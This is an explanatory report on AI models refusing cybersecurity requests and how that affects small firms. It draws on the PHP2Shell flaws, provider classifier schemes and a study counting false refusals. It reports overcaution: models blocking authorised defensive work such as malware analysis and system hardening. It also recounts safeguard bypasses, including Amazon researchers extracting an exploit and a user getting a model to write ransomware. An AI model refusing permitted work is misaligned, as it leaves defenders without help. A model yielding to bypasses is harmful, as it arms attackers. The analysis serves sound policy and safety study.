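# AI model refusals, restricted cyber models and the security of small and mid-sized firms

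## Why defensive security work resembles attack

Public AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer many questions about computer security and refuse others. Both companies also offer less restricted versions only to users they have vetted, to keep hacking capabilities away from criminals. Critics say these limits burden small and mid-sized firms (businesses with fewer than 250 employees, in the EU's definition), which have few security staff and little chance of getting special access, while criminals turn to unrestricted models. The dispute arises because much of protecting a computer involves trying to break into it or working out how someone else did.

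### One flaw in a firm of 40 people

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses the flaw, and a proof-of-concept exploit only demonstrates that this can be done. Software makers fix vulnerabilities by issuing updates, or patches, which customers then have to install.

A hypothetical firm of 40 people sells kitchen equipment to restaurants through its own web shop. One employee looks after the computers alongside other work. The shop uses WordPress, a common website-building program that runs on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two real vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) explains both. If a visitor's request used up its memory allowance at the wrong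 moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. A fatal error could also leave PHP pointing at memory that had belonged to an earlier request. Under certain conditions, either flaw lets an attacker run commands on the server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

The firm had no head start, because details leaked before PHP released its fix. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), a count by the security vendor CrowdSec from its own network, dates the first blocked attempt to more than three hours before the fix. By the following Sunday, 1,187 internet addresses had made such attempts.

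The employee must first find out whether the shop is affected. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) shows that the version number can easily mislead. A server on Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, still reports PHP 8.3.6 after its owner has installed the fix, because Ubuntu adds the fix to the old version. A scanner that looks for the official fixed version, 8.3.36, then raises a false alarm. The copy of PHP that runs at the command line also may not be the one that runs the shop. An employee who can log in to the server can check all this without doing anything that looks like an attack. But if a web agency built the shop and holds the passwords, the employee can only probe it from outside, which is also how attackers begin.

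It is harder to tell whether anyone can exploit the flaw on this particular server. According to Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」汎用的なRCEは当面困難との分析* (2026), a Japanese news report, the security company CrowdStrike examined the public proof-of-concept exploits two days after the release and found that most of them only crashed PHP. A working exploit had to fit its target's version, settings and environment. The danger therefore differed from firm to firm, and measuring it would mean adapting an exploit to a copy of the firm's server and running it, as an attacker also does. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security consultancy NCC Group, who argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be unreachable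 in practice or depend on a rare configuration.

Black Hills Information Security, which monitors other companies' networks, attacked a server of its own to find out whether its alarms would detect the same attack on a customer. Johnson (2026), in *php2shell in the Lab, and Where a SOC Catches It*, describes how the company's staff set up an unpatched server with no outside connection, built a working exploit and ran a command through it on the first try. The sensor on the server could not detect the malicious request, only the command that ran afterwards, and the team wrote two new detection rules based on what it saw. The staff also read through other people's exploits before running any part of them, and found one that gave its author control of the machine of whoever ran it. An employee who cannot read exploit code would want an AI model's help with this check, and would have to paste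 the exploit into the request.

Most 40-person firms have no reason to run such a test. Johnson's own advice is to patch, and an update costs less than a test. A test is worth paying for when the update has to wait. For example, the PHP project no longer issues regular releases for version 8.1 and older, and an online shop whose add-ons need an old version cannot simply upgrade. Its owner has to choose between taking the shop offline, switching off the vulnerable feature and living with the risk, and the choice depends on whether the exploit works on the shop's system.

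Installing the fix is routine maintenance, but checking that it works takes more care. Programs that were already running can keep using the old code until someone restarts them, so sonic0002 advises querying the web server for the version it has loaded. For a stronger check, the defender needs the exploit again, to run it against the repaired server and confirm that it fails.

The work started over two days after the October fixes, when another PHP flaw of the same severity became public, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. The releases that Arghire expected to fix it are dated 19 November in PHP's *News Archive* (2026). For almost four weeks, firms had no update to install for that flaw and could only assess how exposed they were.

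A working exploit can help defenders get a flaw fixed, as it did in the PHP project. A developer under contract to the PHP Foundation, which pays for work on the language, saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024. The security team suspected that the flaw could be exploited but found no concrete way to do it. They could not agree on a repair and let the work stall for months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to run code through the flaw, and from that day the repair took priority over everything else. The PHP Foundation blames the delay on its slow decisions and thin staffing as well as the lack of proof.

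### Malware, break-ins and permission

Suppose an intruder broke into the kitchen-equipment shop's server before it was patched and left a scrambled program there. Someone has to unscramble the program to learn what it stole and where it sent the data. This is malware analysis, often part of incident response, the work of investigating, stopping and repairing a break-in. The defender does not need to attack anything here, but anyone who asks an AI model for help has to show it the malicious code and the intruder's commands. David J. Bianco of Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, lists both among the kinds of work that models obstruct. He cites the AI company Hugging Face, whose usual model refused to help it investigate a break-in in July 2026.

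A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find how an intruder could get in. The tester guesses passwords, runs exploits and moves from machine to machine as an intruder would, but has permission to do so. OpenAI limits authorised work to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. A request to a model usually includes no contract, only the user's claim that one exists, which anyone can make.

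Security people use the term dual-use for a task that serves defence or attack depending on who does it and with what permission. Anthropic published a sorting of such tasks when it brought back its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026. Applied to the 40-person firm, with the middle column added, it comes out like this:

| Work at the firm | What an attacker would gain from the same help | Anthropic's class |
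|---|---|---|
| Installing updates, setting up a firewall, reading logs and alerts, repairing a flaw already identified | Very little | Benign |
| Taking malware apart, responding to a break-in | Little, though the request contains an attacker's material | Benign |
| Scanning systems that anyone can reach, finding flaws that other models can also find | A list of targets and possible ways in | Low-risk dual use |
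| Penetration testing, writing an exploit, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | The break-in itself | High-risk dual use |

Above all these Anthropic sets a class of prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, where it judges that attackers gain far more than defenders.

Reviewing one's own code is hard to classify as defensive or offensive. When the employee asks a model to check the few hundred lines that connect the shop to the stockroom, the work is defensive, because outsiders do not have those lines. But PHP's code is public, and a hard-to-find flaw in it would let an attacker into other people's servers too. Anthropic therefore treats the search for flaws as low-risk or high-risk depending on how hard they are to find.

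Malware analysis and incident response, by contrast, are on Anthropic's benign list, yet Bianco's complaint is largely about them. Both can be true, because the list describes what Anthropic intends to allow, and Anthropic concedes that its filters also block some of these requests. The refusal of a legitimate, authorised request is a false refusal.

### Hosted, open-weight and gated models

How much any of this matters to the firm depends on where the model runs. Hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude run on the provider's computers. The customer sends requests over the internet, and the provider can filter them, record them or close the account. A firm with no technical staff can start using these models in minutes.

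An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run privately and modify. Bianco names two Chinese examples, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Users can run such a model without going through a provider, and they can remove the refusals its makers trained into it. Both legitimate businesses and criminals can do this. But running a large model privately takes expensive processors and people who know how to operate them, which Bianco says most security teams lack. A firm with one part-time IT person is even less likely to have them. Some cloud companies rent out the necessary hardware, but the user then depends on a supplier again.

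A gated model is a model, or a less restricted version of one, that only approved users can access. Sometimes approved users get the same model as the public, with fewer filters around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Fable 5, which is public, and Mythos 5, which is limited to a small number of trusted partners, share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. In other cases the model itself differs. OpenAI found that even after it lifted the surrounding filters, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused some requests, such as running a penetration test on live systems. The company therefore trained a separate version for approved defenders that refuses less. The PHP project had this kind of help when it scanned its code with Claude Mythos and checked reported exploits with a restricted OpenAI service.

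### The complaint, in five claims

Providers refuse because they cannot tell defenders from attackers, and because a capable model can supply skills that an attacker lacks. Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle opposes gating, but she puts this case well in the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She says elite state hackers do not need the help, and the worry is the larger number of people who could attack once a chatbot gives them expertise that takes years to acquire. Restrictions may also give defenders more time to prepare. Anthropic accepts some false refusals, setting its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

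Criticism of this policy comes mostly from people who work in security, some of whom sell to the defenders they speak for, and from people who oppose access controls in general. These critics tend to emphasize different parts of the case, but their combined argument is a chain of five claims.

1. Public models refuse defenders. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, give the problem its name: models turn down authorised defensive requests that are worded like attacks.
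2. Gated models are out of smaller firms' reach. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that when someone other than the market decides who gets access, "the little guy tends to lose".
3. Smaller firms would benefit from the refused help. Baloo's argument is that large organisations can make up for a missing tool with staff and money, and small ones cannot.
4. Attackers are not held back. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, holds that they already have open-weight models only a few months behind the best hosted ones, and would avoid a service that monitors them anyway.
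5. So smaller firms lose on balance.

Baloo comes closest to asserting the whole chain of argument, though cautiously. When asked whether restricted access widens the gap between organisations that can defend themselves and those that cannot, she begins with "I think it might be" and says AI tools could "theoretically" make up for a small firm's missing skills.

Her caution is reasonable, since a claim can be true of one firm and not another. A firm protected by a managed security provider, which runs security for many companies, may benefit from a gated model without applying for one. A firm whose main problems are late updates and stolen passwords may rarely ask for anything a model refuses. And if the restrictions stop even some attackers, the loss has to be weighed against the break-ins they prevented. PHP2Shell also complicates the last claim. The 40-person firm could not have used the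 restricted models that the PHP project worked with, but the patch the firm installed on 21 October came from people who could use them.

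## How models and filters decide to refuse a security request

Suppose the employee at the kitchen-equipment firm pastes a PHP2Shell exploit into Claude Fable 5 and asks how to adapt it to a copy of the shop's server. The model may decline because its developers trained it to. A filter around the model may block the request or the answer. The provider's software may pass the request to an older model, and the provider may later review the account's activity and restrict the account. Providers combine these mechanisms because each one makes mistakes.

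### From the request to the answer

Trained refusal is part of the model itself, so a provider has to train another version of the model to remove it. The other mechanisms run in software outside the model, which the provider can switch off for one customer and leave on for another.

OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, answered 1.5% of them with the outer filters on and 2.0% with the filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for approved defenders, answered 95.0%. Removing the filters had almost no effect on Sol because the model itself refused 98% of the requests. One sample request was for a Mac program that reads a browser's saved cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. Sol declined it with and without the filters, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber,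 an earlier model for approved defenders.

The test covers only work that closely resembles an attack. The filters probably matter more for malware analysis and incident response, because OpenAI acknowledges that they can block legitimate defensive work and recommends using Sol without them for those two tasks.

The main filter is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes a classifier with two stages. First, a probe reads the model's internal calculations as it processes text, screening all traffic and passing on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A language model trained for the purpose then examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it. Anthropic trained this system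 on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks from its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user usually still gets an answer, because most of Anthropic's products send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and show the user a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this works as a safeguard because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 fit that explanation. The classifiers fired throughout the tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

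Rerouting does a defender little harm when the older model can do the job. If a question about firewall settings sets off the filter by mistake, Opus 4.8 can probably answer it. Rerouting a review of the shop's code is riskier, because the older model may miss a flaw that the newer one would have found, and the employee would not know. Rerouting has the same effect as a refusal when the weaker answer lacks what the user needed. Opus 4.8 also has its own security filters, so it may refuse too.

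Monitoring comes last and covers a longer record of traffic. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including that of business customers. It uses the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find harmless requests that the filters blocked. It has ruled out using the records to train new models. Monitoring gives the provider grounds to limit or end a user's access, but it cannot take back an answer the user already has.

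### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains Fable's classifiers to classify requests as prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use or benign. Its lists for these categories cover far more than the 40-person firm's tasks, and each category has an intended response.

| Category | Examples from Anthropic's lists | Intended response of Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, programs that wipe data, attacks that knock a service offline; sabotage of power or water supplies; writing, improving or debugging malware; phishing that delivers malware; hiding from antivirus software; carrying off stolen data; attacks on the internet's routing and address systems | Block everything |
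| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws); guessing or stealing passwords; moving from one machine to the next; writing exploits; security tests of industrial, telephone or payment systems; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Gathering information from public sources; scanning systems that anyone can reach; finding flaws that other models or tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
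| Benign use | Secure programming and debugging; repairing known flaws; installing patches; configuring firewalls; reading logs; incident response; taking malware apart; staff training; disaster planning | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

This scheme does not cover cheating in games, cryptocurrency theft or scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these.

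The top category contains work that defenders also do. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques for evading detection and moving data out of a network, for example to test whether an alarm would go off. It prohibits these techniques anyway because they do great harm and are common in real attacks.

Some tasks at opposite ends of the table look almost the same in a request. For example, the table classes taking malware apart as benign and debugging it as prohibited. Someone investigating the break-in at the shop might paste in the intruder's program and ask why one part fails to run, because the answer would show what the intruder stole. The program's author might ask the same question about the same code. A classifier can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but there may be none.

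Fable 5's limit on searching for vulnerabilities depends on what other models can find, so it changes as they improve. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. One of its hypothetical cases concerns Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have rated as severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

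Such a rule is also hard to apply to a single request. Nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and a request to check code for flaws reads the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to find. Anthropic has since adopted a distinction that is easier to see in the request. Starting with Opus 5, which is less capable than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, Anthropic lets every user search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable 5.1 follows the same rule. Both models still block searches in compiled programs, the form that runs on a computer, because attackers often have access only to that form.

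The kitchen-equipment firm benefits from this change because it has the source code for the program that connects its shop to the stockroom. But a firm that wants to check an accounting program it bought may have only the compiled copy.

### The safety margin, and what later versions changed

Many requests are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful, so a provider has to choose how much apparent risk to allow before blocking a request. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This blocks some harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. It made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

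The margin also limits the damage when someone fools the classifier, because a small error is likely to let through only harmless requests that the classifier would normally block.

Anthropic used this argument in a dispute in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained several vulnerabilities and one demonstration exploit. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the exploit. It concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the margin and had given attackers nothing new. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so defenders lost some help.

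Later releases reversed much of this. Opus 5 has nearly the same list of blocked activities as Fable 5, but SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic made its classifiers less strict and expected them to intervene about 85% less often. Anthropic could do this partly because it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. A defender who does not need the strongest model could therefore get fewer refusals by choosing a weaker one.

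Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that cybersecurity interventions per session fell by roughly 60% for some users with Fable 5.1. Anthropic faced commercial pressure to reduce them. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions.

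Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing on three of Anthropic's products, it blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1 and about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The rules stayed largely the same. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, and blocked security requests still go to Opus 4.8.

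If both reductions applied in full to the same user, about 16 blocks would remain for every 100 that Fable 5 made at its launch. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the two reductions differently. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared had stopped harmless requests. The figures are relative, so they do not show how many defenders the filters still stop.

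Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier should have allowed that kind of task, which leaves out one group of defenders. When Fable 5.2 blocks a penetration tester who has a signed contract, the classifier is working as Anthropic intends, but for the tester it is still a false refusal. Better classifiers can reduce the errors Anthropic counts, but to help the tester, Anthropic has to know who is asking.

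### Why a request rarely shows permission

The text of a request rarely shows who is asking or whether they have permission. For example, the owner of a web shop and a thief may both ask a model to test the shop's login page for weak passwords.

Users can state that they have permission, but the value of that statement as evidence depends on how much more often honest users make it than dishonest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all honest testers mention their permission and only one attacker in 20 claims to have it. The claim would then be ten times as common among honest testers, and a filter could use it as evidence. But if providers began to allow requests on that basis, attackers would start making the claim too, since it takes almost no effort. Once half of them did, it would no longer help to tell the groups apart. A contract pasted into the conversation has the same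 weakness, because the model cannot call the client to check that it is real.

Failing to mention permission doesn't suggest guilt. An employee checking the security of the firm's own shop may not think to mention it, just as few people tell a locksmith that they own their house unless asked.

A stated intention to do harm is more informative than a claim of good intent, since few people gain anything by pretending to be criminals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the support page for its scheme to approve security professionals, prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from approved users.

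Models differ in how readily they accept a claim of permission. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model accepts claims it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Anthropic treats this as a fault and mentions it together with cooperation in misuse. Honest testers would probably welcome it, because a more trusting model turns away fewer of them. When a model has only the text to go on, a developer who makes it more trusting also lets through more false claims, and one who makes it more suspicious turns away more honest users.

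To judge these requests better, a provider needs evidence from outside the conversation. Anthropic asks individual applicants to its verification scheme for a government photo ID, and organisations for their business registration number. A company's own penetration-testing team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That confirmation is only a statement, but it comes from an identified organisation that can lose its access for lying. The check shows who the applicant is, but each later request may concern a different target, and the provider cannot tell from the request whether that target's owner agreed. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get some refusals for work their approval covers.

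A provider that cannot tell which users a restriction covers may have to apply it to everyone. In response to the Amazon report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, requiring Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### Why most blocked requests may be legitimate

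Even an accurate filter can block far more defenders than attackers if attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest.

- Of the 1,000 malicious requests, the filter blocks 990 and misses 10.
- Of the 999,000 legitimate requests, it blocks 49,950 and lets 949,050 through.
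- It blocks 50,940 requests altogether, and 49,950 of these, or 98%, are legitimate.

The filter blocks 5% of defenders' requests, and the 98% figure does not mean that it blocks 98% of defenders. Both percentages describe the same filter, so a critic could quote the higher one and a provider the lower one.

The general rule is short. If *m* is the malicious share of all requests, *c* the share of malicious requests that the filter catches and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then the legitimate share of all blocks is *f*(1 − *m*) / [*f*(1 − *m*) + *cm*]. With *m* at 0.1% and *c* at 99%, the result changes with *f* as follows:

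| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Number wrongly blocked | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 990 | 99% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 990 | 98% |
| 2% | 19,980 | 990 | 95% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 990 | 50% |

Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks from 5% to 2% would let through almost 30,000 more legitimate requests, but 95% of the remaining blocks would still be mistakes. Wrongful and correct blocks would be equal in number if the filter wrongly blocked about one legitimate request in 1,000. The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on how many requests are malicious. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious instead of 1,000, a filter with the original error rates would block 9,900 of them and 49,500 legitimate ones, so the share would fall to 83%. The catch rate has little effect on this share. With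 1,000 malicious requests and a 5% rate of wrongful blocks, lowering the catch rate from 99% to 90% would leave the share at 98% but raise the number of malicious requests that get through from 10 to 100.

Real filters may perform better or worse than the one in this example. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful examples, but a determined attacker may write requests that are harder to recognise than those in a test. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable to the 5% in the example, because it includes sessions with no security questions and also covers the biology and chemistry filters. Wrongful blocks are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. A firm that asks only about updates and firewalls should seldom be blocked, while an authorised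 penetration tester will be blocked constantly, because Fable's classifiers are designed to block penetration testing.

A provider may accept these wrongful blocks if a missed malicious request can do enough damage. A looser filter than the one in the example might catch only 90% of malicious requests but wrongly block just 1% of legitimate ones. It would wrongly block 39,960 fewer legitimate requests than the strict filter and let through 90 more malicious ones, a ratio of 444 to 1. The strict filter is therefore better if a missed malicious request does, on average, more than 444 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

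If a wrongful block costs a defender €20 in lost time, the strict filter breaks even when the average missed request does about €8,900 of harm. Most missed requests will do less harm than that, because many would-be attackers fail or give up. But if one in 1,000 led to a break-in that cost its victims €10 million, the average would be €10,000, and the strict filter would save more than it cost.

The result depends largely on two assumptions. The €20 cost of a wrongful block may be realistic when the employee can turn to the older model or a search engine, but it is far too low during a break-in, when delay gives the intruder more time. The €10 million counts only if the break-in would not have happened without the model's answer. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, letting a malicious request through adds little harm, and the looser filter is better even if each wrongful block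 costs little.

A provider can lose much more by letting a harmful request through than by wrongly refusing a legitimate one, which delays the defender but affects the provider mainly through complaints and lost customers. After the Amazon report, Fable 5 was offline from 12 June until 1 July, although by Anthropic's account the report revealed no dangerous new ability.

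## How often defenders are refused, and what it costs them

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI produced the most detailed count of false refusals. They analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems while professional attackers try to break in. Because the contest was authorised, the researchers treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as a mistake.

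The students were short of time and experience, as the employee at the kitchen-equipment firm would be during a break-in. But they were under constant attack, so they probably asked about intruders and malware far more often than that employee does in an ordinary month.

### One request in eight

The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. The rate varied with the model, the wording and the task:

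| Group of requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| Containing an attack word | 30.5% |
| Containing no attack word | 11.2% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Mentioning permission | 21.8% |
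| Not mentioning permission | 11.6% |

Claude refused about three times as often as Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama still refused one request in 15, because Meta trained it to refuse some requests and the downloadable model keeps that training.

The eleven attack words included "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". System hardening means tightening a computer's settings to leave intruders fewer openings.

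Most surprisingly, the models refused requests almost twice as often when students mentioned that their work was authorised or that they were on the "blue team", the usual name for the defending side. When the researchers had those requests rewritten to leave this out, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such statements may signal that the subject is sensitive, or that the models may have learned to treat them as a warning sign because attackers use them to get around refusals. If either explanation is right, honest testers would get fewer refusals by not mentioning that they have permission.

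### Small groups and rough labels

Some of these percentages are based on very few requests. The models refused 30.5% of requests with attack words, 11.2% of those without and 12.2% overall, so about 5% of the requests, or roughly 120, must have contained an attack word. The models refused about 37 of these and about 250 of the others, so about seven in eight refused requests contained none of the eleven attack words.

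This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the study. Campbell and colleagues call attack vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but it did badly when they tested how well different kinds of information predict refusals. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

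| Information used to predict a refusal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Attack words and mentions of permission | 0.572 |
| Which model received the request | 0.623 |
| Embedding of the request | 0.827 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The researchers conclude from the last score that the models react to how closely a request as a whole resembles harmful material, and that attack words matter because they add to the resemblance. A word like "payload" may nearly triple the risk of a refusal and still account for few refusals, because most requests do not contain it. A defender who avoids such words would then prevent only a small share of refusals.

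The researchers also did not show that the words themselves cause refusals. They describe requests with and without attack words as equivalent in meaning, but they compared all the requests that contained such words with all those that did not. A request that contains "payload" is more likely to concern malware, and the models may have refused it for that reason. An appendix presents the rewriting test as proof that keywords cause refusals, but in the instructions printed there, the researchers ask for the attack words to be kept and only the signs of permission to be removed.

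The evidence on permission is also thin. Roughly 130 requests mentioned it, so the rewriting turned about ten refusals into answers. A model can respond differently to the same request, so some of those refusals might have disappeared if the researchers had sent the original wording again, which they do not report trying. The rewriting also changed other things. In their example, a student asked Llama for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network, "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused, but it answered a version in which a "challenge" replaced the competition try-out and the stated purpose was different.

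The study counted "pentest", short for penetration test, as one sign of permission, although the word also names a kind of attack. The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests that had both an attack word and a mention of permission. By the same arithmetic, that rate is based on about ten requests.

A larger problem is how the researchers identified refusals. They wanted to count outright refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to use. A program labelled an answer a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases. Some phrases, such as "I can't help", clearly indicate a refusal. Others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", also belong in good security advice. A complete guide to hardening a server may warn about potentially malicious traffic, for example. This could explain part of the 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening, the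 highest for any task, even though hardening looks less like an attack than malware analysis does. The program could also miss a useless answer that contained none of the phrases.

To check the program, three of the researchers read 200 answers and decided by majority which were refusals. They found refusals in 35% of the answers, and the program found them in 50%. Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but this does not follow for the overall rate. The program flagged only 12.2% of all answers, so a sample in which it flagged half cannot have been an ordinary random draw from the full set. Suppose the sample contained 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers, chosen at random within each group. The program and the readers agreed on 80% of the labels, which means that:

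- about 65 of the 100 flagged answers were real refusals;
- about 5 of the 100 unflagged answers were refusals that the program had missed.

At those rates, the full set would contain about 190 real refusals among the 291 flagged answers and about 105 among the other 2,099. The total of 295 is close to the original count of 291, so the 12.2% refusal rate may be roughly right even if a third of the flagged answers were not refusals. It could still be wrong by several percentage points, because the estimate of missed refusals is based on five answers. The comparisons between tasks are less reliable than the total, because the errors probably affect some tasks more than others.

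The labels for tasks have a similar weakness. The program looked for keywords in a fixed order and assigned each request to the first task that matched, with log analysis last. A student's request for help reading the logs of a "compromised" server would count as incident response. A request about logs could count as log analysis only if it didn't mention malware, an exploit, an incident or a password, so it is unsurprising that the models refused none of these requests.

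In their methods, Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its score in the contest. This comparison could have shown whether refusals did any damage, but they report no result. The study therefore shows that models refused defenders, but not that the refusals helped an attacker.

### Figures for newer models

All three models in the study date from 2024. Since then, providers have added the safety classifiers described above, and the models themselves have become much more capable. The rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not show how often their successors refuse, or even whether the problem has grown or shrunk. Anthropic has published newer figures, but they measure other things:

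| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2%, from Campbell and colleagues | Answers labelled as refusals in an authorised contest | How newer models behave |
| Under 5%, for Fable 5 at its launch | Sessions in which any safeguard was triggered | How many of those sessions involved legitimate security work |
| About 55% fewer, for Fable 5.2, reported by Pogorelec | The fall in blocked requests since Fable 5.1 | How many blocks remain, and how many are mistakes |

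The Fable 5.2 tests covered Anthropic's chat service, its programming tool Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by 60%, biology blocks by about 40%, and blocks overall by 55%. If these two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Security users would then have met most of the old filters' blocks and gained most from the change.

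OpenAI's test of advanced, attack-like requests is no better as a general guide. A useful measurement would send current models ordinary requests from firms that had confirmed their permission, and have people judge whether the answers were usable. It would also count cases where a weaker model answered in place of the one the customer chose, since the program in the student study would have recorded those as help.

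In Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, Bianco advises security teams to track how often AI models refuse their requests. This suits a company whose analysts send thousands of requests a month, but a firm that sends 20 would learn little, because even a 5% refusal rate would mean an average of only one refusal a month.

### Harmless questions blocked, ransomware written

Individual accounts show that refusals can be unpredictable. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a refusal by Claude Code in April 2026. Helton had asked for help finding interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that the programming tool Git runs automatically at certain moments. He received an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, with a link to apply for verified access and a suggestion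 to switch to an older model if the refusals continued.

A few days later, Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work but warned that writing ransomware was still forbidden. Helton then asked for ransomware, and Claude Code wrote it using Opus 4.7. The safeguards had blocked a harmless question from Helton and later allowed something Anthropic prohibits for everyone. One person's experience cannot show how common either mistake is, and Anthropic has changed its models and filters several times since. But it shows that a system can be too strict and too lax with the same user, so a high number of refusals is not proof of good protection.

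A developer claimed that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. The claim became part of the political argument over Chinese AI, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeated it in July. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that it comes from one user, not a recognised test. If it is accurate, Anthropic's refusals went against its rules, which class repairing known flaws as benign.

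Inconsistent refusals also make it harder for a small firm to plan. If a model always refused to discuss malware, an employee could arrange in advance to get that help elsewhere. When it refuses only sometimes, the employee may not discover the problem until the day of a break-in.

### The Hugging Face investigation

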